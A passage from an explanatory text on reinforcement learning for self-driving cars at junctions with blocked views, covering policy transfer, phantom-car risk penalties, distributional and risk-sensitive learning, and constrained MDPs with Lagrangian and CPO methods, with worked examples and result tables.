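By this measure, a policy that crashes in one run out of 14 is better than one that never crashes, so an agent that had learned to maximize this reward perfectly could still crash regularly. The crash penalty would have to exceed about 14 for the policy that never crashes to score higher. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to shape a reward that brings the collision rate to zero, and other researchers have since added penalties for near misses.

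### Moving the policy to another junction

A car will meet junctions that were not in its training, so Isele and colleagues also tested each Time-to-Go network on the tasks it had not trained for. They used networks trained on only 25,000 crossings to limit overfitting. Every car was visible in these tests.

Networks trained on the single-lane left turn did well on the other single-lane tasks, succeeding in 98.5% of right turns and 97.2% of straight crossings. Their success rate fell to 76.3% on left turns across two lanes and to 60.7% at the six-lane crossing. Training at the six-lane crossing, the hardest junction, did not transfer well to the easier ones either. The network trained there succeeded in only 66.2% of single-lane left turns, compared with 96.3% for the network trained on those turns.

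*Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections* (Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura, 2017) reports the same success rates and shows that nearly all the failures were crashes. The six-lane network crashed in 33.7% of ordinary left turns, and its successful turns took less time than those of the network trained for the task. It did not become more hesitant at a junction it had never seen. The paper gives the crash penalty as −1 instead of −10, which may explain some of the crashes.

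Further training on the new junction helped. Networks already trained elsewhere started with a higher success rate than untrained ones, and some also ended higher. But they became less successful at the original junction, and a single network trained on all five tasks in turn lost some of what it had learned on the earlier ones. A car that had to learn each new type of junction on the road would need more trial and error each time. None of these transfer tests included occlusion, so they do not show whether learned creeping carries over between junctions.

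### Why training stayed in simulation

Isele and colleagues kept the learning in simulation for safety. They do not report how many crashes training caused, but the number of random departures can be roughly estimated. Isele and Cosgun (2017), in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, used a similar Time-to-Go network with an exploration rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and five actions, one of which was "go". At that rate, with ten decisions per approach as in the worked example, about 24,000 of 250,000 approaches would include a random departure. Many would be harmless, but some would put the car in front of traffic.

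The amount of practice needed is another obstacle to learning on the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two small networks on simulated traffic in Tartu, Estonia. One trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the other on 630, and both still performed worse than the best earlier system.

Isele and Cosgun also tried training on data from a real junction, without any live exploration. A car with laser sensors recorded traffic at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, while a person inside noted when a left turn would be safe. The network then practised on the recording. Choosing "wait" advanced the recording, and choosing "go" counted as a success or a crash according to the person's notes. After training on about a minute of data containing some 20 passing cars, the network succeeded on about 80% of a separate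 recording from the same junction.

Practising on recordings cannot hurt anyone, but the recordings do not show how other drivers would have reacted. They would also be of little use for learning to creep, because a recording made from a stationary car does not show what the sensors would have detected from a metre further forward.

Isele and colleagues stayed off the road for safety reasons, but they called unconstrained exploration a useful tool for development. Their agent had learned to pull out very close behind a passing car, which was not how they drove but seemed to suit dense traffic. A safety rule based on their own habits might have kept the agent from discovering the manoeuvre. They cautioned that a car using it too aggressively could confuse and disrupt other drivers. Isele later worked at Honda on filters that remove unsafe actions during training.

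### Later agents that learn to look

Newer agents have learned to gather information with fewer reported crashes, although differences in traffic and simulators make direct comparison difficult. In *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, Jia, Shu and colleagues (2024) replaced the grid with an outline of the visible area made of connected lines. Their agent, Pad-AI, chooses short manoeuvres, such as a tentative move forward or a pause to give way, and follows each for about a second before choosing again. It learned poorly when it had to choose every tenth of a second.

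The deep Q-network was tested in a driving simulator at a T-junction and a crossroads where obstacles hid approaching cars. It crossed without a collision in all 100 runs at each. A planner that ignored hidden traffic crashed in 46% of runs at the T-junction and 77% at the crossroads. A cautious planner that allowed for every place a hidden car could reach never crashed, but it got across in only 23% of runs at the T-junction and 12% at the crossroads.

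The closest competitor was the game-theoretic planner from *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*. It matched Pad-AI's perfect record at the T-junction but crashed in a third of runs at the crossroads. It also took 9 to 19 seconds to compute a plan at these junctions, while Pad-AI took less than a tenth of a second.

A hundred runs without a crash at each junction show only that Pad-AI's crash rate there is below about 3%. That is better than Creep-and-Go's 3.7 to 7.1%, but perhaps not by much. In a more direct comparison, Jia and colleagues gave their own agent the grid used by Isele and colleagues as its input. Its success rate at the crossroads dropped by 31%, which suggests that how an agent represents the hidden area matters a good deal.

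Pad-AI also has a safety check during training. A separate network predicts where other vehicles will go, and the check stops any manoeuvre that would bring the car dangerously close to one of them. Jia and colleagues set the check to intervene only in extreme cases, and the agent still has collisions in training and is penalised for them. The predictions start from observed movements, so the check cannot react to a car that has not yet come into view. Until the car appears, the agent has to rely on the caution it has learned.

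Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pictura* that this caution can emerge without any special treatment of hidden areas. They trained a driving agent, Alberti, by self-play on simulated roads it shared with copies of itself. Alberti receives only simple computer-drawn images from four cameras on its own car, and its reward has no term for looking. They compared it with an agent trained the same way but given the positions of nearby cars, including hidden ones.

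In hundreds of paired tests, both agents took over the same car as it approached a blind corner that hid another car. Alberti approached more slowly and was further from the hidden car when it came into view. At similar corners that hid nothing, Alberti was just as cautious, whereas the other agent sped up because its input showed that the road was clear. An agent trained with full information may therefore never learn to slow down for a blocked view.

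The problem can also affect agents that learn by imitating an expert. *LEAD* (2025) limits a simulated expert driver to what the learner's sensors can detect and makes it brake more carefully. The learner's score on one driving benchmark rose by 11 points.

Across all of Yin and colleagues' simulated driving at medium traffic density, Alberti caused a collision in 6.0% of vehicle episodes, each lasting up to about two minutes, compared with 4.3% for the agent with full information. On layouts taken from real roads, Alberti had the lower rate, at 0.6% compared with 1.5%. Yin and colleagues do not give a crash rate for blind corners alone, and neither result shows how many collisions the slower approach prevents.

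Other robots have also learned to look before moving. *LEAP* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to control its camera as well as its body, with rewards only for progress towards a goal. The robot reached the goal in 92.7% of tests on unfamiliar terrain, within 4.6 percentage points of a version that was given the maps. But learning such behaviour can take a lot of training. Alberti drove about 35 million kilometres in simulation during its longest training run, and *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is too inefficient in practice to teach robots to gather information.

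## Penalising risky situations before a crash occurs

The deep Q-network that learned to creep received a penalty for danger only when it crashed, so it received none for a blind crossing that happened to go well. In 2020 Danial Kamran and three co-authors at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) tried a reward that penalises risky situations whether or not a crash follows. Their agent was also a deep Q-network that learned at junctions with a blocked view.

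### A phantom car where the view ends

Penalising a blind crossing requires some measure of the danger from cars that the sensors cannot detect. The KIT team assumed the worst case by placing a phantom car on every crossing lane at the point where the view ends, the closest a hidden car could be, and having it drive at the speed limit. The network received the distance and speed of each phantom along with those of the visible cars. Because this list is organised by lane, it suits junctions of different shapes better than a grid does. However, Jia and colleagues, who built Pad-AI, note that nobody had adapted the method to moving obstacles, such as a passing lorry.

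The risk calculation then treats real cars and phantoms alike. For each one, the ego vehicle has two ways to stay safe. It can stop before the conflict zone, the patch of road that both paths share, or it can leave the zone before the other car gets there. The second option depends on a time gap:

$$g_i = t_i^{\text{arrive}} - t_i^{\text{clear}}$$

Here $t_i^{\text{arrive}}$ is when car $i$ reaches the conflict zone and $t_i^{\text{clear}}$ is when the ego vehicle has left it. A large positive gap is safe, and a negative one means that the other car arrives while the ego vehicle is still in the way. (The formula printed in the 2020 paper subtracts in the opposite order, which does not fit the thresholds given with it.)

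Only one of the two options has to work, so the risk from each car is the lower of the two. The overall risk is that of the most dangerous car:

$$\text{risk}=\max_i\,\min\left(\text{risk}_i^{\text{stop}},\ \text{risk}_i^{\text{leave}}\right)$$

The reward gives this risk a weight of 0.8 and the ego vehicle's speed a weight of 0.2.

Taking the better option separately for each car can understate the risk. Suppose the ego vehicle has gone too far to stop before the near lane but can still stop before the far one. It can clear the near lane ahead of a car coming from the left, and it can stop for a car coming from the right, so the formula gives a low risk for each. But if there is no room to wait between the lanes, stopping for the car from the right leaves the ego vehicle's rear in the path of the car from the left. The team's later safety check, described below, requires a single manoeuvre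 that works for every lane.

### How far the ego vehicle needs to see

An example with invented figures shows what the phantom demands. The ego vehicle starts from rest, accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and has to cover 8 metres to clear the conflict zone:

$$t^{\text{clear}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 8}{1.5}}\approx 3.3\text{ seconds}$$

The phantom drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. We measure its distance to the middle of the ego vehicle's path, and the conflict zone begins 3 metres before that point. If the view ends at 40 metres, the phantom reaches the conflict zone after $37/13.9\approx 2.7$ seconds, about 0.6 seconds before the ego vehicle is clear. If the view ends at 70 metres, it arrives after $67/13.9\approx 4.8$ seconds, about 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle is clear. For a gap of half a second, the ego vehicle needs to see about 55 metres.

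When a parked van causes the problem, the ego vehicle solves it by creeping forward, which moves the phantom back along the lane until the gap is large enough.

The result depends heavily on the phantom's assumed speed. In Hubmann's planner, phantoms travel at 30% above the speed limit, and at that speed the ego vehicle would need to see about 71 metres. With a view of 55 metres, a hidden driver going that fast would arrive after 2.9 seconds, before the ego vehicle was clear, even though the gap had appeared safe when the phantom was assumed to travel at the limit.

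### Tests with short-range sensors

The KIT team ran the experiment over 5,000 episodes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They compared their agent with a deep Q-network penalised only for collisions, and with a hand-written rule that allowed crossing only when the worst case was safe. The tests included dense traffic, severe occlusion, noisy measurements and a sensor range cut to 40 metres. The agent penalised for risk acted more safely than the one penalised only for collisions and was less overcautious than the rule.

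With the 40-metre range, the car never crossed under the rule because, as in the example, a phantom 40 metres away always arrives before a car starting from rest can clear the junction. Creeping forward does not help when the sensor's range, rather than an obstacle, limits the view, so the gap still counts as unsafe however long the car waits.

The learned policy did cross. Its reward included a penalty for risk, which could be outweighed by the reward for moving. If both terms range from 0 to 1, the penalty for one step at full risk cancels the reward for four steps at full speed, so crossing with a few risky seconds can score higher than waiting forever. In the example, the policy would cross even though a car just beyond the sensors' range might arrive 0.6 seconds too early. An alert driver could probably still stop, since a car at 50 km/h needs about 26 metres with a second to react and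 hard braking at 8 m/s². But the ego vehicle would be relying on that driver, which the phantom was meant to prevent.

Neither result is clearly right, because a car that never crosses is useless and one that crosses with a 40-metre view risks a collision with traffic it can't see. Assuming the worst case can also exaggerate the danger, since most hidden stretches of road are empty most of the time. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, make this criticism of methods that allow for every place a hidden car could reach. They train a model to map the risk from both traffic flow and possible collisions. On recorded traffic, they report gains of 0.78 times in minimum time to collision and 1.67 times in average time to collision over the best earlier occlusion-aware method.

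### Learning about danger without a crash

The main advantage of a risk penalty is that the agent receives it every time it takes the risk. In the blind T-junction, an agent could make 100 blind crossings before its first crash. With a phantom, it would have been penalised on the first crossing, even though the road was empty.

A collision penalty also gives no information about how close the agent came to a crash. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) isolated this effect with a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not sense. The pillars stayed in roughly the same place in every episode, so the arm could learn where they were from its rewards. When it was penalised only for contact, the arm learned the shortest path that avoided contact and passed 9.6 mm from the pillars. Adding a penalty that began 8 cm from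 a pillar and grew as the arm got closer widened the clearance to 47.9 mm, but made the path about 19% longer.

When Hao made the pillars thicker than in training, the arm with the extra penalty still reached its goal without contact in more than 88% of runs at every thickness. Without the extra penalty, the success rate fell below 10% for the thickest pillars. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger instead produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

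Hao also measured collisions during training. The proximity penalty ended them at least eight times sooner, but it did not prevent the early ones, because the arm had to go near a pillar before it could receive the penalty. Similarly, at a junction, the KIT agent had to pull out in front of a phantom to learn that this was penalised, and sometimes a real car would have been there.

The arm is only a partial analogy, because the pillars barely moved and their positions could be memorised, whereas hidden traffic is different on every approach. A driving agent needs some cue in its input, such as how far it can see, to know when the penalty applies.

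### Risk penalties at other junctions

Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, used a similar phantom. They filled the whole hidden stretch of each lane with one long vehicle driving at the speed limit. Their reward penalised near misses as heavily as crashes, and counted crossing less than 10 metres in front of another car as a near miss. The other cars never braked, so the agent could not learn to rely on them to brake.

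The agents were tested on 13 road layouts, with 1,000 runs on each. An agent trained with blocked views learned to creep forward and succeeded in 87.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for one trained only with a clear view, which often waited at the line until time ran out. But the agent trained with blocked views had more crashes and near misses, in 11.9% of runs compared with 7.4%. A tuned rule based on time to collision did about as well as that agent, with 84.1% successes and 12.1% crashes and near misses. On the hardest layout, two three-lane crossings in a row, the agent's rate of crashes and near misses rose to 32.1%, compared with 13% for the rule.

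*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) measures risk in more detail by scoring how close each nearby vehicle or obstacle is to a worst-case collision. For a crossing vehicle, it calculates the time to collision if that vehicle and the agent's car both accelerated towards each other as hard as they could. The penalty starts at seven seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. For vehicles in the same lane, the desired distance is long enough for the one behind to stop if the one ahead brakes suddenly. Only the most dangerous vehicle counts, as in the KIT reward.

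They also removed the penalty for running out of time. They point out that when a collision is the only danger the reward penalises, an agent stuck behind an obstacle can do better by driving into it than by waiting, because the penalties for delay add up. The reward for Creep-and-Go had the same problem.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with and without the risk term and tested them in CARLA at three junctions not used in training. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, first without the risk term and then with it.

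| Traffic | Collision | Left the road | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 35.5 → 19.6 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 64.0 → 73.1 |
| Medium | 53.9 → 30.5 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 45.5 → 60.6 |
| Dense | 62.7 → 38.8 | 0.0 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 48.4 |

The risk term cut collisions by between a third and a half. In dense traffic, the agent had 24 percentage points fewer collisions but left the road 13 points more often, apparently because it swerved to keep its distance. Even the better agent crashed in one out of five runs in light traffic. It drove from camera and laser images, without phantoms, so these results provide little evidence about hidden cars.

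Designers can also train a model to estimate the risk term instead of writing it by hand. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), a neural network estimates collision risk as a number between 0 and 1, which becomes part of the reward. The paper treats the junction as an ordinary MDP, so the network predicts how the cars in its input will behave, not whether other cars are hidden.

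### Learning the whole range of outcomes

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of an action's possible returns, whereas a Q-value gives only their average. The agent can then prefer actions whose bad outcomes are less bad. A common measure of how bad these outcomes are is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it covers only the worst tenth.

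In the blind T-junction, an agent that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes in effect multiplies the chance of a crash by ten. The highest chance of a crash at which it will still cross blind therefore drops from one in 218 to about one in 2,180. At a 0.3% chance of a crash, crossing blind has a higher average value than creeping (0.967 against 0.95), but its worst tenth of outcomes averages only 0.67, so the cautious agent creeps.

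Giving more weight to rare disasters works only if the agent's estimates already include them. After 100 blind crossings without a crash, the worst tenth of the agent's experience is as good as the rest, so the method has no crash to give more weight to.

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) combines distributional learning with phantoms, which are hypothetical cars placed where the ego vehicle cannot see. A safety check simulates one step ahead, assuming that the phantoms drive at maximum speed and that every visible car behaves in the worst possible way. If the ego vehicle could then neither stop before every lane nor clear all of them in time, an emergency manoeuvre replaces the agent's action. The agent receives 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for an intervention, which also ends the training episode, so it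 learns from interventions instead of crashes.

The agent trained with a different $\alpha$ in each episode, so one network could drive cautiously or boldly on request. The table compares it with an ordinary deep Q-network and with a rule that always takes the fastest action the safety check allows. All of them used this check. The first number is the average crossing time in seconds. The second measures how abruptly the check intervened, and lower values mean a smoother ride.

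| Policy | Perfect measurements | Noisy measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 7.7 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 92.3 |
| Deep Q-network | 20.0 / 10.8 | 21.4 / 14.2 |
| Distributional, fastest setting | 9.8 / 25.0 | 8.8 / 43.1 |
| Distributional, smoothest setting | 11.7 / 10.0 | 11.1 / 25.5 |

With perfect measurements, the distributional agent at its smoothest setting needed about as little intervention as the deep Q-network and crossed in little more than half the time. With noise, it needed more intervention but still took half as long. The comparison somewhat favours the distributional agent, because Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ on the test scenarios and reported the best for each measure.

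The safety check kept every policy free of collisions in training and testing, partly because the simulated measurement errors never exceeded the maximum it allowed for. Kamran and colleagues write that risk penalties without such a check produce policies that have no guarantee of safety and are often too conservative when uncertainty is high. They cite Kamran's own 2020 reward as an example of the second problem.

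Newer results also cast doubt on CVaR as a dependable fix. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank the agent's objectives in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent estimates a separate distribution of returns for each objective and discards actions that are clearly worse on a higher-ranked one before considering the next. When the agent compared whole distributions, it collided in 21.7% of runs in light traffic and 51.2% in dense traffic. When it used CVaR for the comparison, with the other settings unchanged, the rates rose to 44.8% and 73.8%. The researchers suggest that reducing a distribution to a single number makes the choice of action more sensitive to estimation errors.

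With a stricter comparison, the collision rates fell to 17.5% in light traffic and 35.3% in dense traffic, against 24.8% and 53.8% for a standard distributional agent trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. The rates were slightly lower, at 13.6% and 33.5%, when the ranking was applied only during driving and not also during training, although the agent then left the road more often. The plain deep Q-network with the 2025 risk term had crashed in 19.6% and 38.8% of runs at similar junctions, so a year of more elaborate methods had brought only a modest improvement, as far as two separate experiments can be compared.

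Another approach is to estimate the agent's own uncertainty. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* trains several networks on different samples of the same experience and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. In simulated junctions with blocked views, this allowed the agent to balance risk against time. It may not help with a rare hidden car, however, because if none of the samples contains a crash, the networks can all rate crossing blind as safe.

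How cautious the agent should be at a given moment is also an open problem. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) states that a fixed $\alpha$ adapts poorly when conditions change. Adjusting it while driving requires a reliable indicator of risk, which may be missing when much of the scene is hidden. The theory is also at an early stage, as *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (2026) formally extends distributional learning to POMDPs but leaves risk-sensitive objectives to future work.

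Some researchers have concluded that a cautious objective needs a separate safeguard. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) trains a risk-averse ensemble and adds a safety filter, on the grounds that reinforcement learning without safety constraints remains vulnerable to risk.

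## Setting a limit on expected collisions

Every reward described so far required a designer to decide how bad a collision is compared with a delay. A poor choice can make regular crashes worthwhile, as the reward for Creep-and-Go did. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates an alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a fixed fine, and the training program raises the fine while the car's collision rate is above that limit.

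### How the penalty rises

The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). It keeps the reward and adds a separate cost, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy that earns the highest expected total reward $J(\pi)$ while its expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

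If a run ends at the first collision, a limit of 0.01 allows a crash in one run out of 100 on average.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to solve such problems. It turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

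The agent learns from its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. After each round of driving, the training program compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier by a step size $\alpha_\lambda$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\alpha_\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)\right)$$

The blind T-junction, with its 20% chance of a hidden car, illustrates this. A crash now gives a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. The passengers are also in a hurry, so creeping carries a penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.05. Crossing blind then earns an average reward of 0.80, and creeping earns 0.68. The limit is 1%, the step size is 2, and each round consists of 1,000 approaches. To keep the example simple, the agent always finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

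| Round | Multiplier | Value of crossing blind | Value of creeping | Crashes | New multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 200 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.724 | 0.680 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0 | 0.74 |

The penalty starts to rise only after 200 crashes, and creeping becomes the better choice after another 200. Halving the step size would double the total from 400 to 800 crashes.

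The multiplier then falls by 0.02 after every round without a crash. By round 12 it is 0.58, too low to deter the agent, so the agent crosses blind for a whole round and crashes 200 more times. From then on the agent crosses blind in one round out of twenty, which makes its long-run crash rate exactly 1%, as the limit requires.

Simulated cars show similar swings. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe behaviour rose and fell as two Lagrangian methods trained in each of three driving scenarios, one of them an intersection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) classify limits on expected cost as soft constraints and warn that they can permit violations, especially early in training.

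### Keeping to the limit throughout training

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to solve this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They pointed out that the multiplier update guarantees only that the policy at the end of training will meet the limit. Their method, CPO, lets the policy change only slightly at each update. It uses recent experience to predict the new policy's cost, and calculates the multiplier from scratch each time. If no small change would satisfy the limit, the update concentrates on reducing the cost.

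They proved that the cost after an ideal update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in expected cost that results, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one.

This guarantee can be very loose. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If an update made a careful agent pull out blind 1% of the time, $\epsilon$ would be $0.01\times 0.2=0.002$. The extra term would then be 2.8, which is too large to limit the crash probability because a probability cannot exceed 1.

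CPO did better in practice than this suggests. In tests with simulated robots, it kept the cost close to the limit, while the ordinary multiplier method often overshot. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the multiplier method stayed near the limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase.

Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reached a different conclusion. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots have to avoid hazards. The paper compared each method with PPO, a common learning algorithm that was trained without a cost limit. CPO's final policies went over the limit by 59% of the amount that PPO's did, while those of two Lagrangian methods went over by only 2 to 3% of that amount. However, the Lagrangian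 methods earned about a quarter to a third of PPO's reward, compared with 78% for CPO.

Ray and colleagues also argued that researchers should count costs throughout training, not only in tests of the final policy. They recommended dividing the total cost by the number of steps, so a lower figure means fewer unsafe events per step. By this measure, the Lagrangian methods still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost.

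### Six limits at a crowded junction

In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied cost limits to a single crossroads with traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, where the ego vehicle faces several dangers at once. It has to turn or go straight while a cyclist runs a red light, a car follows one metre behind, and another car drives alongside and may change lanes. The cyclist starts to react when the ego vehicle is 25 metres away, and then rushes across (40% probability), gives way (30%), or slows down before riding out (30%). Braking hard for the cyclist risks a collision with the car behind, and swerving risks one with the car alongside.

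Each of these three road users has two limits, one on collisions and one on risk before a collision. A collision has a cost of 50, and the limit on the expected collision cost is 0.1, which corresponds to a collision in 0.2% of runs. The risk cost is an estimated collision probability multiplied by the change in the ego vehicle's speed that the collision would cause. The probability is above zero only when the time to collision is under 1.5 seconds. The reward also contains fixed penalties for collisions and risk, so the method does not depend on the limits alone.

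This risk cost measures harm to the people in the car and gives little weight to the cyclist. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 90 kg cyclist and bicycle changes speed by about 6% of their relative speed, compared with 50% if it hits another car of the same weight. At equal probability and relative speed, a collision with another car therefore counts almost nine times as much as one with a cyclist.

Having several limits can also stall learning. If one penalty pushes the policy to brake sooner and another pushes it to brake later, their effects can cancel out. BAP-SRL, short for Bayesian adaptive priority safe reinforcement learning, tries to prevent this by multiplying each penalty by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is an estimate of the probability that limit $k$ is critical at that moment. With the paper's settings, and leaving out a tiny constant, it is

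$$w_k=\sigma\left(3\Delta_k+\ln\lambda_k+\rho_k\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term $\Delta_k$ measures how dangerous the current action looks, and the multiplier $\lambda_k$ is high if the agent has had trouble meeting the limit before. The designers set the fixed priority $\rho_k$ to 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If every multiplier is 1 and $\Delta_k$ is 0, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12 in that order. If $\Delta_k$ is 1 instead, they are 0.95, 0.82 and 0.73.

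These weights give almost no protection at the start of training, when each multiplier is only 0.001. Even if $\Delta_k$ is 1, the cyclist's weight is then about 0.02, and the penalty it applies to is also tiny. The multipliers change only once every 200,000 steps, or nearly three hours of simulated driving. Until the first change, nearly all the incentive to avoid crashes comes from the fixed penalties in the reward.

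The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision, in total and by road user, and the average time of the successful runs. CRPO is another way of combining the six limits.

| Method | All collisions | Cyclist | Car behind | Car alongside | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no limits | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| CPO | 34.3 | 21.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
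| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 17.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 16.9 |

BAP-SRL had the lowest collision rate and drove faster than the plain Lagrangian method, averaging 13.3 km/h against 11.2, but its ride was less smooth. Most of the reduction in collisions came from hitting the cyclist less often, and much of that was due to the designers' ranking of road users by priority. When they gave all three road users the same fixed priority, the total collision rate doubled to 18% and the rate for the cyclist rose to 9%.

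Lian and colleagues report using 100 test runs. BAP-SRL crashed in nine of them, which is compatible with a true crash rate of about 4 to 16%, so its lead over CRPO could be partly luck. It much more clearly failed to meet its own limits. Together, the three collision limits allow a crash in 0.6% of runs, and the trained policy crashed 15 times as often.

The paper plots the collision rate during training but does not give the number of crashes. Training lasted four million steps, or about 56 hours of simulated driving, enough for about 12,000 runs of 17 seconds each. Even if the agent had crashed as rarely throughout training as it did in the final tests, it would have crashed more than 1,000 times.

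The experiment did not test occlusion. The simulator gave the agent the exact positions of nearby road users, including the cyclist, but not the cyclist's intentions. Lian and colleagues list occlusion and sensor noise among the limitations of their work.

### Crash counts from training

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports how many unsafe events occurred in training. Its method, COX-Q, learns from stored experience as well as new driving. When the expected cost is above the limit, COX-Q explores in directions that it predicts will raise the reward and lower the cost.

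They tested it at a crossroads and a T-junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle had to turn left and then change lanes. The table compares it with three other constrained methods. The first figure is the number of collisions and departures from the road in training, and the second is the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs.

| Method | Crossroads | T-junction |
| --- | --- | --- |
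| SACLag | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 |
| CAL | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 |

COX-Q produced the safest final policy at both junctions, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training. ORAC came second in the tests but had more than twice as many unsafe events during training as COX-Q, a difference that test results alone would not show. Each method had only one training run, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

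Training covered about 36 hours of simulated driving, so at the T-junction COX-Q had an unsafe event roughly every 70 seconds. Li and colleagues set a limit equivalent to one unsafe event in 1,000 runs, and the agent exceeded it throughout training. In the tests, the agent collided in 0.6% of runs at the crossroads and about 1% at the T-junction. Li and colleagues do not describe any blocked views.

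The choice of cost also affected what the agent learned. When Li and colleagues assigned a lower cost to leaving the road than to a collision, the agent learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other cars. Costs based on time to collision sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

### What an average limit permits

Even an agent that meets its limit may behave recklessly at times. Suppose it crosses blind on one approach in twenty at the T-junction and creeps on the other nineteen. Its crash rate is

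$$0.05\times 0.2=0.01$$

This mixture satisfies a 1% limit, although each blind crossing carries a 20% risk. The limit applies to the average over all approaches, so the careful ones offset the reckless one. With the hurried passengers from the earlier example, this mixture is the best policy the limit allows. Its average reward is 0.686, compared with 0.68 for always creeping.

An agent can also knowingly take an action whose expected cost exceeds the limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B has no rocks. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time checks tunnel A. If it detects rocks, the expected cost of entering rises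 to 8, yet the best policy under the limit still enters. This is allowed because the sensor is equally likely to detect no rocks, in which case the expected cost is 2, and the average of 8 and 2 meets the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) defends this kind of reasoning. It treats the limit as a budget that the agent uses up as it acts, and shows that the agent's later choices are optimal for whatever budget remains. That may suit the operator of a large fleet who cares only about the total number of crashes, but the people in the hidden car gain nothing from the nineteen careful approaches.

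A stricter option is to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, using the conditional value at risk (CVaR) from the previous section. When the cost is either 0 or 1, this only tightens the limit on the average. With a crash rate of 1%, the worst 5% of runs have an average cost of 0.2. Reducing that to 0.01 requires a crash rate of 0.05%, but the agent could still cross blind on one approach in 400.

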